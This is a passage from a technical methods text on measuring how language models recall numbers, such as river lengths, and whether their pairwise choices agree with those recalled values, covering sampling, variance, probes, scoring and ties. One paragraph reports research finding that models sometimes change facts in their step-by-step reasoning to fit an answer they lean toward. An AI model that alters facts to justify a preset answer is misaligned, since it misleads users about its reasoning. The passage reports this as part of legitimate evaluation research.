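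Digit paths also become less practical for longer numbers. If the tokenizer encodes "094" as one token, that position has up to a thousand candidates, and the five most likely may cover little of the probability. With an open model, the experimenter can avoid the limit of five by reading probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The method is unsuitable when the model reasons before answering, because the answer's probabilities then depend on the reasoning that came before it. The result is exact only for the prompt used, so the experimenter still needs to test several wordings.

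A few dozen ordinary samples are a good check on the arithmetic. In Gu and Shen's tests, eight models wrote long lists of digits, and the gap between each digit's average token probability and its frequency in the list averaged 0.04 or less. A much larger gap in a recall study would suggest a missed spelling or a mistake in handling the end of the number.

### Reading the spread from hidden states

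In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) estimated the spread of a model's numerical predictions before it had written a digit. They gave Llama-2-7B sequences of numbers to continue and drew 100 samples of the next number for each sequence. They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict seven quantiles of those samples from the model's internal activations at the end of the sequence. The quantiles included the values below which 5 and 95 percent of the samples fall.

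The training penalty for a predicted quantile *q* at level τ, given a sample *y*, is

max(τ(*y* − *q*), (1 − τ)(*q* − *y*))

At τ = 0.95, the loss is 9.5 when the prediction is 10 units below the sample and 0.5 when it is 10 units above. This imbalance pushes the prediction up until only about 5 percent of samples lie above it.

On artificial sequences, the probe's predicted 90 percent intervals contained between 90.5 and 91.3 percent of the model's samples. When the probe was trained and tested on real data from the same collections, coverage was 88.5 percent. It fell to 82.1 percent on collections absent from training, and to 67.7 percent when the probe was trained only on artificial data. A related probe for the mean predicted the true next number about as well as the average of 20 to 25 samples.

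All of this work concerned time series. Recalling the length of a river may use different internal features, so an experimenter would have to train a new probe on recall questions and check its coverage on them. Training the probe still requires repeated sampling to build the training set, as well as access to the model's activations, and a probe trained on one model does not carry over to another. The effort might be worthwhile for many thousands of entities in one open model.

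### Splitting the variance by prompt

Before pooling values from different wordings, the experimenter should find out how much of the variation comes from sampling and how much from the wordings. With the same number of samples for each prompt, the total variance is the sum of two parts:

total variance = average variance within a prompt + variance of the prompt averages

Suppose three prompts ask about Lisbon and each gets four replies, in thousands of people.

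| Prompt | Replies | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population of the city of Lisbon | 540, 550, 550, 560 | 550 | 50 |
| Number of residents in the city of Lisbon | 540, 560, 560, 580 | 560 | 200 |
| Population of Lisbon, including its suburbs | 2,800, 2,900, 2,900, 3,000 | 2,900 | 5,000 |

The twelve replies together have an average of 1,337 and a standard deviation of about 1,106. The within-prompt part of the variance is (50 + 200 + 5,000) / 3 = 1,750, and the between-prompt part is about 1,222,000, or 99.9 percent of the total. The large standard deviation arises because the model gives fairly steady figures for two different quantities, not because it recalls Lisbon's population poorly. Without the third prompt, the within-prompt part is 125, the between-prompt part is 25 and the standard deviation of all the replies is about 12.

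The third prompt should be removed because it is about a different quantity. Removing a prompt because its values conflict with the model's comparisons would be wrong, since that would bias the data toward agreement. Splitting the variance into between-prompt and within-prompt parts can also fail to reveal that replies are about different quantities. If a prompt contains only the name "Lisbon", some replies may give the value for the city and others the value for the metropolitan area, and the difference is then counted as within-prompt variance. A histogram for each prompt would show the two clusters.

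Even the remaining variance of 25 between the first two prompts may be noise. An average of four samples has a sampling variance of roughly the within-prompt variance divided by four, which is about 31 here, so two prompts with identical recall distributions could easily produce averages this far apart. With only one sample per prompt, the experimenter cannot separate between-prompt variance from within-prompt variance. *Brittlebench* (2026) adds a term for differences between items and shows that the result is equivalent to a standard analysis of variance with prompts nested within items, so ordinary statistical software can estimate each part of the variance for a whole set of rivers at once.

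*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) uses the between-prompt share of the total to measure how sensitive a model is to phrasing. This share can differ greatly between tasks. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026) found that prompts explained 36 percent of the variance in the originality of models' ideas, and repeated sampling explained 11 percent. For the number of ideas, prompts explained 4 percent and sampling 34 percent. Most of the rest came from differences between models. These were creative tasks, so the percentages are weak evidence about river lengths, but they are a reason not to assume that the split for one attribute holds for another.

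The split also helps in planning the sampling. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the variance of an average over *N* prompts with *M* samples each:

variance of the average = between / *N* + within / (*N* × *M*)

With a between-prompt variance of 400, a within-prompt variance of 900 and a budget of 100 replies, five prompts with 20 samples each give an estimated mean with a variance of 80 + 9 = 89, while 20 prompts with five samples each give 20 + 9 = 29. More samples from the same five prompts could never bring the variance below 80. But using 20 prompts leaves only five samples for judging the shape of each prompt's distribution, so ten prompts with ten samples each is a sensible compromise for a first run.

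Adding prompts and samples does not average out the effect of a setting that stays fixed, such as the temperature or the parsing rule. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* recommends varying such settings across designs or reporting how sensitive the result is to them.

### How many samples are enough

Calderon and colleagues used a bootstrap to justify collecting eight responses per question. This method estimates sampling error by repeatedly redrawing from the data already collected. For each of several sample sizes, they redrew the responses 1,000 times and recomputed the share of facts for which more than half of the gradable responses were correct. With eight responses per question, the middle 90 percent of the results spanned less than one percentage point.

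That is good evidence that eight responses are enough for their purpose, which was to estimate a share across 2,150 facts. Errors on individual questions largely cancel out in such a share, but not in an estimate for a single river. If a model gives the right answer half the time, there is about a 29 percent chance that eight responses will contain two or fewer right answers, or six or more.

Describing a numerical distribution requires more than a count of right and wrong answers, because the spacing of the values and the rare values both matter. If a length has a probability of 5 percent, eight samples will miss it about two times in three, 50 samples about 8 percent of the time, and 100 samples less than 1 percent of the time. Rare lengths can determine how far the ranges for the Elbe and the Vistula overlap. Small samples give especially poor estimates of the outer quantiles, since the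 95th percentile estimated from eight replies is essentially the largest reply. Studies that need the whole distribution therefore draw more samples. Piskorz and colleagues used 100 per input, and Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, used 50 per question to represent the range of a model's text answers.

About 100 replies per entity, spread over the wordings, is a reasonable start. The experimenter can then split them randomly into halves, keeping the wordings balanced, and check whether the halves give similar quantiles. The number of replies a particular pair needs depends on how close *r* is to one half and how precisely *r* must be estimated. The same replies for the Elbe can be used in every pair that includes it, so a thousand rivers would take 100,000 short replies, compared with the roughly 4.5 million that Calderon and colleagues collected.

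### Asking the model for its own spread

Asking the model once for the range of lengths it might give, or asking it to write out 100 answers as if someone had asked 100 times, would take much less compute. But there is little reason to think that the numbers from either request would match the recall distribution.

Gu and colleagues tested an easier version of the task, in which the prompt states the distribution and the model only has to draw from it. They asked for one value per call and compared the values from many independent calls with the target. The targets were a uniform choice among ten digits, a uniform choice between 0 and 1, and a normal distribution. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro failed on all three. If a model had drawn as instructed, the chance of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one would have been below 10⁻⁴¹ in every case. Models favoured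 numbers such as 7 and 42, and Qwen3 returned only 42 when asked for a random number from 1 to 100 with reasoning switched off. Neither changing the temperature nor letting the models reason first solved the problem.

The later stages of training may be partly responsible. When asked for a random digit with reasoning off, OLMo3-7B-Think assigned a 69 percent probability to 3. The base version, which had not gone through those stages, assigned no digit more than 14 percent.

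Lists written in one reply sometimes did better, at least for uniform targets, but they failed on normal distributions. Gu and Shen's results suggest that even a list with the right proportions can be a poor substitute for independent draws. They asked models for long lists of the digits 1 to 9 in which 4 should appear with probability 0.2 and each other digit with probability 0.1. Averaged over the list, DeepSeek-v3's token probabilities were within 0.016 of the target per digit. At individual steps they were off by an average of 0.182, because the model put nearly all its probability on one digit, which the earlier entries largely determined.

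Repeated sampling can be reliable for measuring recall even though models are poor random samplers, because the two tasks are different. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the model had to match a distribution that someone else had specified. A recall prompt has no target to match, so if a model gives 1,094 km far more often than its training data would justify, that preference is part of what the experimenter wants to measure.

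Larger models could turn a random number in the prompt into a correct draw from a stated distribution, so randomness is easy to supply from outside. That would help only if the model could first state its recall distribution correctly, and Kirchhof and colleagues found that models struggle to do this for text answers. They tested whether a model's summary of its possible answers carried the same information as 50 sampled answers. A second model filled in missing words from a further answer, once using the summary and once using the samples, and a good summary led to nearly the same predictions as the samples. Even reasoning models had trouble describing their range of answers directly, but they produced faithful summaries when first given a set of sampled answers.

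## Scoring a choice against a range of recalled values

Suppose an experimenter has asked a model for the lengths of two rivers many times, in separate conversations, and obtained these recall distributions.

| River | Recalled lengths | Mean | Median | Most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 km (60%), 1,000 km (40%) | 820 km | 700 km | 700 km |
| B | 800 km (60%), 650 km (40%) | 740 km | 800 km | 800 km |

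River A is longer by 80 km if we compare the means, but river B is longer by 100 km if we compare the medians or the most frequent values. A value drawn for A is smaller than one drawn for B only when the values are 700 km and 800 km, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The two rivers share no recalled lengths, so there are no ties and *r* is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The percentages apply to only one sampling temperature.

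When the model names A as the longer river, its choice agrees with the means and contradicts the medians. The experimenter therefore has to decide what a choice should agree with before scoring it.

### One best answer or the whole range

Using a point estimate is reasonable because someone who asks how long a river is wants one number, and the model's belief is arguably the best single answer it can give. If that answer is 700 km, the samples at 1,000 km are artifacts of random sampling, and it would be unfair to fault a choice for contradicting them. The model may also compare a single length for each river internally, in which case the spread of its stated lengths doesn't affect the choice.

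Point estimates also put all the rivers in one consistent order, which *r* need not do. Suppose a model gives each of three lengths equally often for three other rivers: 820, 840 and 890 km for the first, 810, 860 and 880 km for the second, and 830, 850 and 870 km for the third. The first is longer than the second in five of the nine possible pairs of draws, the second is longer than the third in five of nine, and the third is longer than the first in five of nine. A model whose choices followed *r* would therefore form a cycle. Direct comparisons sometimes form cycles anyway. In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues found cycles or contradictory ties in 15.22 percent of small sets of answers that Llama-3.1-70B compared in pairs, though most of these violations involved ties.

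The argument for a point estimate is weaker than it looks, because "best" has several meanings. The mean gives the smallest expected squared error, the median gives the smallest expected absolute error, and the most frequent value is the most likely to be exactly right. In the example, these estimates don't all give the same answer about which river is longer, and the mean for A is a length the model never outputs. A point estimate can also change abruptly. If the share of samples at 700 km fell from 60 to 49 percent, A's median would rise from 700 to 1,000 km and reverse the order of the rivers, while *r* would rise only from 0.64 to about 0.71.

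The more basic objection is that comparing the most frequent recalled values may not be the best way to compare the rivers. If the recall distributions represent the model's information about the two lengths, and its errors about them are independent, A is the longer river with probability 0.64. A is then the sensible choice, even though the most frequent value for B is longer. An experimenter who used the most frequent values would record this sensible choice as a contradiction.

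Whether a spread of answers represents uncertainty is a separate question. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) express a similar reservation about the probabilities that models state. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, they treat coherence as a property of the responses, which may or may not correspond to anything the model believes.

Work on models that grade text offers some evidence about which summary is most useful. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models score answers separately from 1 to 9 and read off the probability of each score. They then predicted which of two answers people preferred, using several ways of comparing the two score distributions. One was the probability of superiority, defined as

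*P*(*X* > *Y*) − *P*(*X* < *Y*)

where *X* and *Y* are independent draws from the two distributions. Without ties this equals 2*r* − 1, or 0.28 for the two rivers. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on two collections of human preferences when the judge did not reason first. A predicted tie counts as half right.

| Summary of the scores | GPT-4o, RewardBench | GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench |
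|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable score | 84.0 | 80.5 | 72.2 | 71.9 |
| Median | 84.6 | 80.2 | 73.6 | 73.9 |
| Mean | 88.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 81.5 |
| Probability of superiority | 87.8 | 83.3 | 78.9 | 81.4 |

The mean and the probability of superiority were almost equally accurate, and both beat the most probable score and the median by roughly 3 to 10 points. Much of that advantage came from ties. On RewardBench, the most probable scores were equal in 17 percent of GPT-4o's comparisons and 35 percent of Llama's. In the remaining comparisons, Wang, Zhang and Choi found little difference in accuracy between the most probable score and the mean. With a 99-point scale, the median's accuracy for Llama on MT-Bench rose to 80.1 percent, compared with 81.3 percent for the mean.

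Lengths in kilometres are closer to the 99-point scale than to the 9-point one, so the choice of summary may matter less for rivers than it does in the table. The test also measured agreement with human preferences, not with the judge's own comparisons. The test gives a fair reason to distrust the most frequent value, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the mean and *r*.

For measuring recall, *r* is the better default because it uses the whole range and does not jump when the distribution changes slightly. Computing the order under the mean, the median and the most frequent value is still useful. If all three agree with *r* for nearly every pair, the choice of summary hardly affects the result. If they often disagree, a single figure for internal consistency depends as much on the experimenter's choice of summary as on the model.

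### Three scores

Internal consistency measures how often a model's choice matches the river with the larger point estimate. If the model names river A as longer than river B a fraction *c* of the time, its score for that pair is *c* when the point estimates make A longer and 1 − *c* when they make B longer. When the means make A longer but the medians make B longer, a model that names A 64 percent of the time scores 64 percent with means and 36 percent with medians.

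Draw agreement checks one sampled choice against one sampled pair of lengths. The two match if the draw makes A longer and the model names A, or if the draw makes B longer and the model names B. As the choice and the lengths come from separate conversations, we can multiply their probabilities:

draw agreement = *rc* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*)

The last score is the gap *c* − *r*, which is positive when the model names A more often than A wins in independent draws of the two lengths.

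| Model's choices | *c* | Internal consistency, means | Internal consistency, medians | Draw agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names A 64% of the time | 0.64 | 64% | 36% | 53.9% | 0 |
| Always names A | 1 | 100% | 0% | 64% | +0.36 |
| Always names B | 0 | 0% | 100% | 36% | −0.64 |
| Picks at random | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | −0.14 |

The first model's choices match its recall distributions exactly, with *c* = *r*, yet its draw agreement is 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 = 53.9 percent, barely above chance. The model that always names A reaches 64 percent. Rearranging the formula shows why:

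draw agreement = (1 − *r*) + (2*r* − 1)*c*

When *r* is above one half, draw agreement rises with *c* and is highest when the model always gives the same answer. Raw agreement therefore rewards determinism rather than a match between the two probabilities. The model could score the full 64 percent by always naming A because A is more famous.

The width of the recall distributions also limits draw agreement, which can never exceed the larger of *r* and 1 − *r*. Draw agreement is therefore a poor score for ranking models. A model with *r* = 0.99 and *c* = 0.80 has a draw agreement of 79.4 percent, far above the 53.9 percent of a model with *c* = *r* = 0.64, although the first model's choices fit its recalled lengths less well. Draw agreement is useful for predicting how often someone who asks each question once will see a contradiction.

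The gap avoids both problems, but different computations can produce the same gap. We would expect a gap of zero if the model drew a length for each river and compared them, though a fixed computation can produce the same probability. A gap of +0.36 might come from a model that always picks the more famous river, one that compares its mean lengths, or one that works out that A is probably longer and always gives the likelier answer. The last two use recalled lengths but choose more decisively than a comparison of independent draws would.

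It therefore helps to record both whether *c* and *r* are on the same side of one half and how far apart they are. Over hundreds of pairs, the experimenter can plot *c* against *r*. Points along the diagonal are consistent with a model that compares independent draws, while a steep S-shaped curve through the middle is consistent with one that nearly always picks the likelier river. If fame alone drives the choices, *c* should not depend on *r* among pairs with a similar difference in fame.

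Averaging over the two orders of the names can hide the effect of order on the choice. Suppose the recalled values imply a probability of 0.64 for A, and the model names A with probability 0.84 when the prompt lists A first and 0.44 when it lists B first. The average is also 0.64, so the overall gap is zero, even though the gaps in the two orders are +0.20 and −0.20. The experimenter should therefore report the gap for each order before combining them.

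Averaging the probabilities from the two orders keeps information that averaging the final answers would lose. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, which could call either answer better or declare a tie after some reasoning. Taking the most probable verdict in each order and then combining the verdicts predicted 56.7 percent of human preferences on RewardBench. Averaging the probabilities before choosing a verdict raised this to 73.1 percent. When the two verdicts conflict, the model is often much more confident in one than in the other, and the verdicts alone don't record that difference.

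### A parallel in paired probabilities

The difference between draw agreement and the gap has a close parallel in work on stated probabilities. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) gave small open models pairs of claims in which exactly one claim had to be true. In one case, a sealed box held a single token that was either red or blue. The model reported the probability of red in one call and of blue in another, and the two should have added up to one. Each prompt also included a starting probability and the probabilities reported by four peers, and the researchers reversed these numbers when they switched colours.

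Let *X* be the reported probability of red and *Y* that of blue, with means μ*ₓ* and μ*ᵧ*. Imel and Qi distinguish two discrepancies:

discrepancy of means = |μ*ₓ* + μ*ᵧ* − 1|

discrepancy of draws = the average of |*X* + *Y* − 1| over independently paired reports

The discrepancy of means cannot exceed the discrepancy of draws, because positive and negative errors cancel in the means but not in the individual absolute values. In their example, each report is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. Both means are 0.5, so the discrepancy of means is zero. The four equally likely sums are 0.4, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.6, which miss 1 by 0.6, 0, 0 and 0.6, so the discrepancy of draws is 0.3.

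The same inequality applies to the rivers. Give a recalled order the value 1 if A is longer and 0 if B is longer, and code the choices in the same way. The average absolute difference between a sampled order and a sampled choice is the chance that they disagree, and the absolute difference between their averages is |*c* − *r*|. Hence

|*c* − *r*| ≤ 1 − draw agreement

For the model with *c* = *r* = 0.64, the left side is zero and the right side is 0.461, so all its disagreement comes from sampling. For the model that always names A, both sides are 0.36.

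Imel and Qi drew 80 reports for each wording of six such pairs at a temperature of 0.2. For Llama-3.2-3B, when the prompt included a record of the true outcome, the discrepancy of draws was 0.184 and the discrepancy of means was 0.168, so averaging removed only about 0.016. Using a single greedy report instead gave 0.200, which overstated the discrepancy of means by almost a fifth. In every other combination of model and evidence, the two sampled measures were equal. For Qwen3-4B with the record in the prompt, all 80 reports for each prompt were identical.

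The low temperature probably kept the effect of sampling small, but Andrews and Sarkar found something similar at temperature 1. They asked GPT-OSS-120B for the probability that a share price would move by various amounts and checked whether the answers were consistent with each other. In one case, it gave two adjoining ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. Averaging up to five answers to each question improved coherence only modestly, because 95 percent of the answers were the same in all five runs. Averaging could remove more variation from recalled lengths that vary as much as those of rivers A and B.

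Imel and Qi also warn that estimating the discrepancy of means from sample averages biases it upwards. Chance errors push the sum of the averages above or below 1, and taking the absolute value makes both kinds of error add to the discrepancy. With the 0.2 and 0.8 reports, the true discrepancy is zero, but the estimate would average about 0.08 with 20 draws per wording and about 0.04 with 80. The estimated |*c* − *r*| has the same bias. An experimenter can correct for it by squaring the gap and subtracting the expected noise.

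Averaging signed gaps instead of absolute ones would avoid the bias, but could hide real disagreement. On 24 real claims that fact-checkers had refuted, Imel and Qi found that Qwen's paired probabilities summed to only 0.02 more than one on average, while the average absolute discrepancy was 0.29, because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. For rivers, the signed average also depends on which river in each pair is labelled A. It becomes meaningful if A is always the more famous river or always the one listed first, since it then shows whether choices favour that river more than the recalled lengths do.

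### Estimating *r* from samples

With *n* recalled lengths for A and *m* for B, the experimenter can compare every A draw with every B draw and take the share in which A is longer:

estimated *r* = (number of pairs with A longer) / (*n* × *m*)

Statisticians use the same count in the Mann–Whitney test, a common way to compare two samples. Suppose 20 draws for A contain ten lengths of 700 km and ten of 1,000 km, and 20 draws for B contain ten of 800 km and ten of 650 km. Of the 400 pairs, A is longer in all 200 that include a 1,000 km draw and in the 100 that pair 700 km with 650 km. The estimate is 300/400 = 0.75, well above the true 0.64, although each sample has only two more draws of the rarer length than expected.

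The 400 pairs are not 400 independent samples, because each recalled length appears in 20 of them. If one A draw had been 700 km instead of 1,000 km, ten pairs would have changed together. Imel and Qi likewise note that pairing every report on one wording with every report on the other adds no information beyond what the original draws contain.

To find the standard error, let *V*ₐ measure how much A's chance of winning varies with the A draw. In the example, 700 km beats a random B draw with probability 0.4 and 1,000 km with probability 1. The variance of these two values, weighted 60 to 40, is 0.0864. The corresponding variance for B, *V*ᵦ, is also 0.0864. The variance of the estimate is

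[(*m* − 1)*V*ₐ + (*n* − 1)*V*ᵦ + *r*(1 − *r*)] / (*n* × *m*)

| Draws per river | Pairs | Standard error of *r* | If the pairs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 0.094 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.042 | 0.005 |

With 20 draws, treating the pairs as independent would make the estimate look four times as precise as it is, and with 100 draws, more than eight times. Using all the pairs is still slightly more precise than matching the first A draw with the first B draw and so on, which would give standard errors of 0.107 with 20 draws and 0.048 with 100.

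A bootstrap is easier than the formula, but it should redraw the A lengths and the B lengths separately, with replacement. Redrawing from the list of pairs would again make the score look more precise than it is. For an average over many pairs of rivers, the bootstrap should also redraw whole rivers, because an unlucky sample for one river affects every pair that includes it.

The choice probability *c* also has sampling error. With 100 sampled choices and *c* = 0.64, its standard error is 0.048, which makes the standard error of the gap √(0.042² + 0.048²), or about 0.064. A gap of 0.10 on one pair of rivers could therefore easily be due to chance. Even if the true gap were zero for every pair, the average absolute measured gap would be about 0.05. Reading *c* from the token probabilities removes its sampling error for that prompt but leaves the error in *r*.

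When samples come from several wordings, we must also decide whether to compare an A length from one wording with a B length from another. In the earlier example, the Elbe is longer than the Vistula under each of two wordings, so *r* is 1 if we compare lengths only within the same wording. Pooling the wordings gives 0.75, because it also compares the Elbe's 985 km from one wording with the Vistula's 1,047 km from the other.

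A comparison prompt has only one wording, which may well shift both lengths in the same direction. This is a reason to estimate *r* within each wording and average the results. The pooled figure is also worth reporting, and a large difference between the two means that the wordings move both rivers' lengths together. With ten draws per wording, each estimate is rough, but the average over ten wordings is much steadier.

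### Asking for the lengths and the choice together

All these calculations assume that the two lengths and the choice come from separate conversations. Asking for all three in one conversation would take fewer queries, but the score would then mostly measure whether the model can compare two numbers it has already written. Once the model has written that A is 700 km long and B is 800 km, it can name B by comparing those numbers. That answer would count as agreement even if the model always names A when asked directly.

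Using a shared conversation also changes the lengths the model gives. The value of 0.64 for *r* assumes independent draws, but the second length in a conversation may depend on the first. In the example, A is shorter only when the model gives 700 km for A and 800 km for B. Even if the model gives each length as often as before, these two could occur together in anywhere from 20 to 60 percent of conversations, so the probability that A is longer could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. Some of this dependence may be sensible, for instance if the model gives both rivers' lengths from their most distant source. Asking for both lengths in one conversation and for the choice in another would show how much the dependence matters, without showing the model the lengths when it chooses.

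In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models how they intended to behave in a task and then gave them the task. Within one conversation, stated intentions and related attitudes predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people, with an average correlation of 0.40 over tasks on risk-taking, honesty and yielding to others' opinions. In separate conversations, the link collapsed for yielding to others' opinions and survived mainly where something outside the prompt, such as training, fixed the behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish agreement that comes from a stable property of the model shaping both answers from agreement that depends on the first answer being in view. Testing in separate conversations is the only way to tell these apart. Recalled lengths come from training, so their link to comparisons may hold up better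 across separate conversations than the link that collapsed, but that needs testing.

Andrews and Sarkar found an even larger effect of asking questions together. GPT-OSS-120B gave incoherent probabilities when each of 14 related questions had its own conversation. When one prompt contained all 14, the incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. Putting an event and its complement in one prompt also helped, but pairing less closely linked events made the answers less coherent. The model can therefore reconcile related answers when the questions share a prompt, even though the answers it gave separately were incoherent.

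If a model makes its choice before recalling the lengths in the same conversation, it may adjust the lengths to fit the choice. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. The models reasoned step by step and answered each question ten times. The researchers flagged a pair when a model mostly gave the same answer, yes or no, to both questions and this matched a general leaning towards that answer. The share of flagged pairs ranged from 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49 percent for GPT-4o-mini. The model had often changed a fact between the two questions, such as a film's release date.

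Arcuschin and colleagues consider whether different wordings led the models to recall different facts. In the eight models with enough flagged pairs to analyse, a median of 52 percent of those pairs involved changed facts and no change of argument, so varying recall could explain them. They argue against that explanation because the models tended to give the correct value for one question and a wrong one for its reverse. This is suggestive, but a wording that shifts recall would also produce that pattern consistently. In a median of 18 percent of the pairs, the facts stayed the same and the argument changed, which is firmer evidence that the answer can shape the reasoning. They also found signs of the models' leaning toward an answer in their internal activations before the reasoning began.

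For a direct comparison without visible reasoning, separate conversations give the cleaner test. When a model reasons before choosing, the lengths in its reasoning should be scored separately, because they may differ from the lengths it gives when asked about each river alone. Reasoning can also narrow the range of answers. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that when GPT-4o explained its judgments before scoring, the average standard deviation of its scores on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. Comparing choices made after reasoning with lengths recalled without it could therefore create a gap unrelated to shortcuts.

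An experimenter can measure how strongly a visible number affects the choice by setting that number directly. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) uses a similar design with yes or no questions about the same subject. It places a "Yes" in the model's first reply in one conversation and a "No" in the other, then measures the change in the model's answer to a second question. The two conversations are identical up to that word, so any difference in the second answer must come from it. For the rivers, the first reply could give A's length as 700 km in one conversation and 1,000 km in the other, before a question about which river is longer. The change in *c* would measure the effect of the written length, which a score from an ordinary shared conversation mixes with whatever the model would have chosen anyway.

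## Handling ties and near-ties

Language models often round the numbers they recall, so they can easily give two rivers the same length. The recall-implied probability *r*, as defined so far, counts a draw of two equal values as a win for B. Researchers also use "tie" for other situations, which need different treatment.

| What people call a tie | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal true values | Two stadiums each hold 40,000 people | Neither choice is correct, so the pair is useless for accuracy but fine for internal consistency |
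| Equal recalled values | The model gives 1,200 km for both rivers | The draw implies no order and needs a scoring rule |
| *r* close to one half | Each river is longer in about half of the draws | The recalled lengths barely favour either choice |
| No stable choice | The model answers "equal", or changes its choice when the names swap places | The comparison has no clear winner |

These situations can occur separately. Two stadiums may both hold 40,000 people while the model always recalls 40,000 for one and 38,500 for the other, which makes *r* equal to 1. The model may also recall 1,000 or 1,400 km for one river and 1,100 or 1,300 km for another, each half of the time. The recalled lengths are never equal, yet each river is longer in half of the draws. This pair is a near-tie because the recall distributions overlap so much that *r* is close to one half. The model may still name the same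 river every time when asked which is longer.

A choice that changes with the order of the names is the hardest case to interpret. The model may strongly favour whichever name comes first, or it may have almost no preference. Recording a tie hides this difference, and so does averaging the two orders.

### Scoring equal recalled values

Suppose a model recalls river A's length as 1,200 km (70%) or 1,250 km (30%), and river B's as 1,200 km (80%) or 1,150 km (20%).

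| Length of A | Length of B | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 km | 1,200 km | 0.56 | Equal |
| 1,250 km | 1,200 km | 0.24 | A longer |
| 1,200 km | 1,150 km | 0.14 | A longer |
| 1,250 km | 1,150 km | 0.06 | A longer |

A is longer in 44 percent of draws, B is never longer, and the two are equal in the other 56 percent. The value of *r* depends heavily on how we treat these ties.

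- Counting them against A gives *r* = 0.44.
- Giving half credit for them gives *r* = 0.44 + 0.56/2 = 0.72.
- Dropping them gives *r* = 0.44/0.44 = 1.00.

Counting equal draws against A follows the definition literally, but the resulting 0.44 makes B look more likely to be the longer river, even though B is longer in none of the draws. The result also depends on which river is labeled A. Swapping the labels would give an *r* of 0, and the two probabilities would add up to 0.44 instead of 1.

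Half credit assumes that a model with equal lengths for both rivers is equally likely to name either. A model that drew one length for each river, compared them and guessed when they were equal would name A 72 percent of the time. Half credit suits a forced choice, where the model has to name a river whatever it recalls. The formula for draw agreement still works if an equal draw counts as half a match, and the Mann–Whitney test uses the same convention. In the formula for the standard error of *r*, the variance of a score that can be 0, ½ or 1 has to replace the term *r*(1 − *r*), which changes the value in this example from 0.20 to 0.06. For a bootstrap, the only change is to score each equal pair as one half.

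Dropping equal draws assumes they would have split in the same proportion as the others. In this example, the remaining 44 percent all favor A, so the 56 percent that are equal are effectively counted for A too. The model that guesses when its recalled lengths are equal would then have a gap *c* − *r* of −0.28, although it followed those lengths exactly. Dropping equal draws does little harm when they are rare.

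If the comparison prompt allows the answer "equal", it is better to keep all three outcomes. The recalled lengths imply probabilities of 0.44 for A, 0.56 for "equal" and 0 for B. Suppose the model's answers have shares of 0.50 for A, 0.45 for "equal" and 0.05 for B. The differences are 0.06, 0.11 and 0.05, and half their sum, 0.11, is the smallest share of answers that would have to change to match the implied probabilities. But offering "equal" may change how the model chooses, so these results should stay separate from forced-choice results.

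### What rounding hides

A model that outputs 1,200 km for both rivers may still represent one internally as slightly longer. If it rounds to the nearest 50 km, the lengths behind two equal answers could be 1,185 and 1,215 km. All the equal draws might favour A, or all might favour B, so *r* could lie anywhere from 0.44 to 1.00. Choice probabilities of 0.50 and 0.95 would both fit the recalled lengths, but 0.20 would not. Reporting this range beside the half-credit value shows how much of a result depends on rounding.

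Rounding can also create an order where there is none. If the model gives 1,094 km for one river and 1,100 km for another, the second comes out 6 km longer, but 1,100 may stand for anything between 1,050 and 1,150. The share of replies ending in 00 or 50 gives a rough idea of how often the model rounds each river's length. The experimenter can also ask for the length to the nearest kilometre in a separate run. The extra digits are informative only if they recur from sample to sample, because the model may be making them up.

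Converting units can break ties by accident. A reply of 680 miles converts to 1,094.35 km, which is about a third of a kilometre longer than a reply of 1,094 km. Rounding converted lengths to the nearest kilometre avoids this. Rounding everything more coarsely is a mistake, because it treats gaps inconsistently. To the nearest 100 km, 1,149 and 1,151 become 1,100 and 1,200 although they differ by only 2 km, while 1,151 and 1,249 both become 1,200 although they differ by 98 km.

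### Models of a judge that can declare a tie

Statisticians have studied ties in paired comparisons for decades, in settings such as wine tasting and sports. Much of this work extends the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which assigns each item a positive strength π and sets the probability that A beats B at πₐ / (πₐ + πᵦ). Agresti (1992) gives the example of tasters who compare chardonnays two at a time. The original model has no outcome for a taster who prefers neither wine.

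Rao and Kupper added one in 1967 with a parameter θ, which is at least 1:

*P*(A wins) = πₐ / (πₐ + θπᵦ)

*P*(B wins) = πᵦ / (πᵦ + θπₐ)

The remaining probability goes to a tie. On each comparison, the judge perceives a noisy difference between the two items and declares a tie if that difference is smaller than a threshold, log θ. *A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons* (2013) interprets this threshold as the judge's inability to tell the items apart. When θ = 1, there are no ties and the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry.

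Davidson's model of 1970 ties the probability of a draw directly to the two winning probabilities:

*P*(tie) = ν√(*P*(A wins) × *P*(B wins))

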